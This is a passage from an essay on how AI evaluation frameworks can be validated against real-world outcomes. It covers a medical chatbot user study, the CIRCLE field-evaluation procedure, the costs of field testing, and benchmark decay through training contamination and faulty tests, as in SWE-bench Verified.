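People who used a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and no better at choosing what to do. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often did not include it in their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

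The drop from 94.9 to under 34.5 percent may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was right, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of next step is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick exactly one. On that measure, people using the models scored at least 12 percentage points lower than the models alone, and no better than people using a search engine.

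Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. The researchers matched the conditions in their descriptions to 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the corresponding problem right. Simulated patients usually got a problem right in all ten attempts or in none, whereas real people varied, and the simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's. This is another reason for caution about the AI audiologist, whose consultations were all with simulated patients.

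The study shows that MedQA cannot predict which medical problems people will handle badly with a chatbot's help. It included only three models, so it leaves open whether MedQA can pick the best chatbot for the public. Testing that would take more chatbots with a wider range of results.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's vague worry and a well-described case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study cited in the paper, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A benchmark that begins with a complete case omits much of the work it is supposed to test.

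Bean and colleagues' study only approximates real use. Its participants were not ill, and they read about their assigned symptoms in a description that included irrelevant details. Real patients know their own symptoms better but may be frightened, so they might do better or worse than the participants did. The study also used models from 2024. Current models are much more capable, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether users benefit from such gains. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a larger trial of the same kind. It enrolled 6,360 people, compared a chatbot with ordinary internet search, and finished in July 2025. It also uses written descriptions, so it can test whether the finding holds in another country but not whether it holds for people who are ill.

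### CIRCLE, a procedure for field evaluation

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) sets out a procedure for evaluating AI systems where people use them. The procedure has six stages, and each produces a document that the next stage starts from. The paper's example is an invented school considering a chatbot.

| Stage | What happens in the school example | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Teachers, school leaders and the community say what concerns them, such as people relying too much on the chatbot | Context brief |
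| Identify | Evaluators turn the concern into behaviour they can observe, and plan how to record it | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Teachers with different levels of experience try the chatbot, including some who don't normally use AI | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Evaluators code the transcripts and compare them with automated tests of the same behaviour | Findings synthesis report |
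| Learn | Evaluators discuss the results with the people who raised the concern | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | The school tracks use and learning over time, and revises the concerns if conditions change | Continuous monitoring plan |

The first stage is the most useful for avoiding circularity, because teachers and parents choose the outcome and have no reason to pick one that a particular chatbot already does well on. Briggs, Westling and Skeadas work out the second stage in more detail in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*. To measure reliance, for example, evaluators could look at how a student responds when the chatbot marks a correct answer as wrong. A student who objects is using independent judgement, and one who always gives in is relying on the chatbot too much.

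Briggs and colleagues say that field testing uses actual users and settings. But in their sample activities, students work remotely on 10- to 15-minute tasks that evaluators choose, which is closer to a controlled study with participants than to a normal school term. Evaluators could learn more about real use from the chatbot's ordinary logs and from the work students later do without it, although collecting these raises privacy problems that a short task avoids.

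CIRCLE would also have to be extended to validate a framework, because it is a procedure for deciding whether a particular system suits a particular setting. A team could complete all six stages with one chatbot. To test a framework, the team would have to score several chatbots with the framework beforehand, assign them to different classes or schools, and check whether the scores predict what happens there. The case for CIRCLE itself rests on argument and an invented example. Schools could test it by running both CIRCLE and a conventional evaluation and seeing which better predicts the problems that arise over the following year.

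### Realism, control and cost

A more realistic study can give equally strong evidence about causes. The trials in Sweden and Kenya both took place in ordinary clinics and assigned people at random. Researchers in the field mainly lose the ability to explain a result, because a patient may ask a relative as well as the chatbot, or a maker may update its chatbot halfway through. Bean and colleagues could trace failures to particular messages because they had every conversation and knew the right answer to every case.

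The time and money these studies take are a larger obstacle. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in under two months. The Swedish researchers, however, enrolled their first women in April 2021 and published the results on interval cancers in January 2026. If a chatbot study took that long, the chatbots it tested would be out of use before the results were published. Schwartz and colleagues accept that their own procedure is slower and more expensive than automated tests, and that many teams could not sustain it alone.

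One compromise is to test in stages, starting with cheap tests and field-testing only the systems that pass. Bean and colleagues recommend something similar, moving to more realistic conditions once chatbots succeed with written descriptions. This saves money and protects patients, but a cheap test with the wrong tasks, like those of the early Web Track, will reject good systems before anyone sees them in use. A team can guard against this by also field-testing a few systems that did badly on the cheap test, provided that they are safe.

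A team that can afford only one field comparison should spend its money on measuring a more immediate outcome well, and state how it assumes that outcome affects the final one. For example, a comparison of four chatbots with a few thousand patients might show whether the rubric predicts who reaches the right care. Medical research may already have established whether reaching the right care improves health.

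### After others start building to the framework

Field evidence covers the systems that existed when researchers collected it. Once a framework is well known, developers build systems to satisfy it, and its scores may then predict outcomes less well, as happens when systems and automated judges adapt to each other.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and runs tests on the code the model writes. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

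Exposure in training grows as a benchmark ages, whereas faulty tests are there from the start but matter most once scores approach the maximum. If 5 percent of the tests reject correct solutions, a model that scores 98 percent must be producing the particular solutions that at least some of the faulty tests expect, probably because it has seen them. A higher score near the maximum may therefore reflect memorization.

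New problems and corrected tests would repair both faults, but passing the tests would still be only a proxy for whether the code is good enough to use. Code can pass every test and still be so hard to read that the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would refuse it. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes a benchmark, launched in October, that grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the company's own comparison, 49.1 percent, so the benchmark still has room to distinguish between strong models.

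A score for whether a maintainer would merge a change is much closer to what software projects need, but it is still a prediction. To validate it, researchers could submit changes from several models to projects that had agreed to take part, without saying which model wrote each one. The researchers would record which changes maintainers merged and which of those they had to undo within a year. Someone other than Cognition should run the study, because Cognition sells coding agents. Developers will also start building systems to score well on FrontierCode, so a good result would need repeating.

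The owner of a framework can plan for this from the beginning:

1. Give each version of the framework a date, and state which kinds of systems, users and tasks the field evidence covers.
2. Ask the maker of every new system whether it used the framework during development, and report results for the two groups separately.
3. Repeat a small field comparison with current systems at fixed intervals, and publish how much difference a point on the framework makes.
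4. Decide in advance how weak the relation may become before the framework has to be revised or withdrawn.

Suppose each extra point on the patient-advice rubric originally meant that 3 more patients in 100 got the right care. Two years later, among chatbots built to the rubric, each extra point means only 0.5 more. A health service still using the old figure would expect a chatbot with a 3-point lead to help 9 more patients in 100, when the true number would be 1.5. The old figure would still be better for comparing two chatbots built before the rubric was published.
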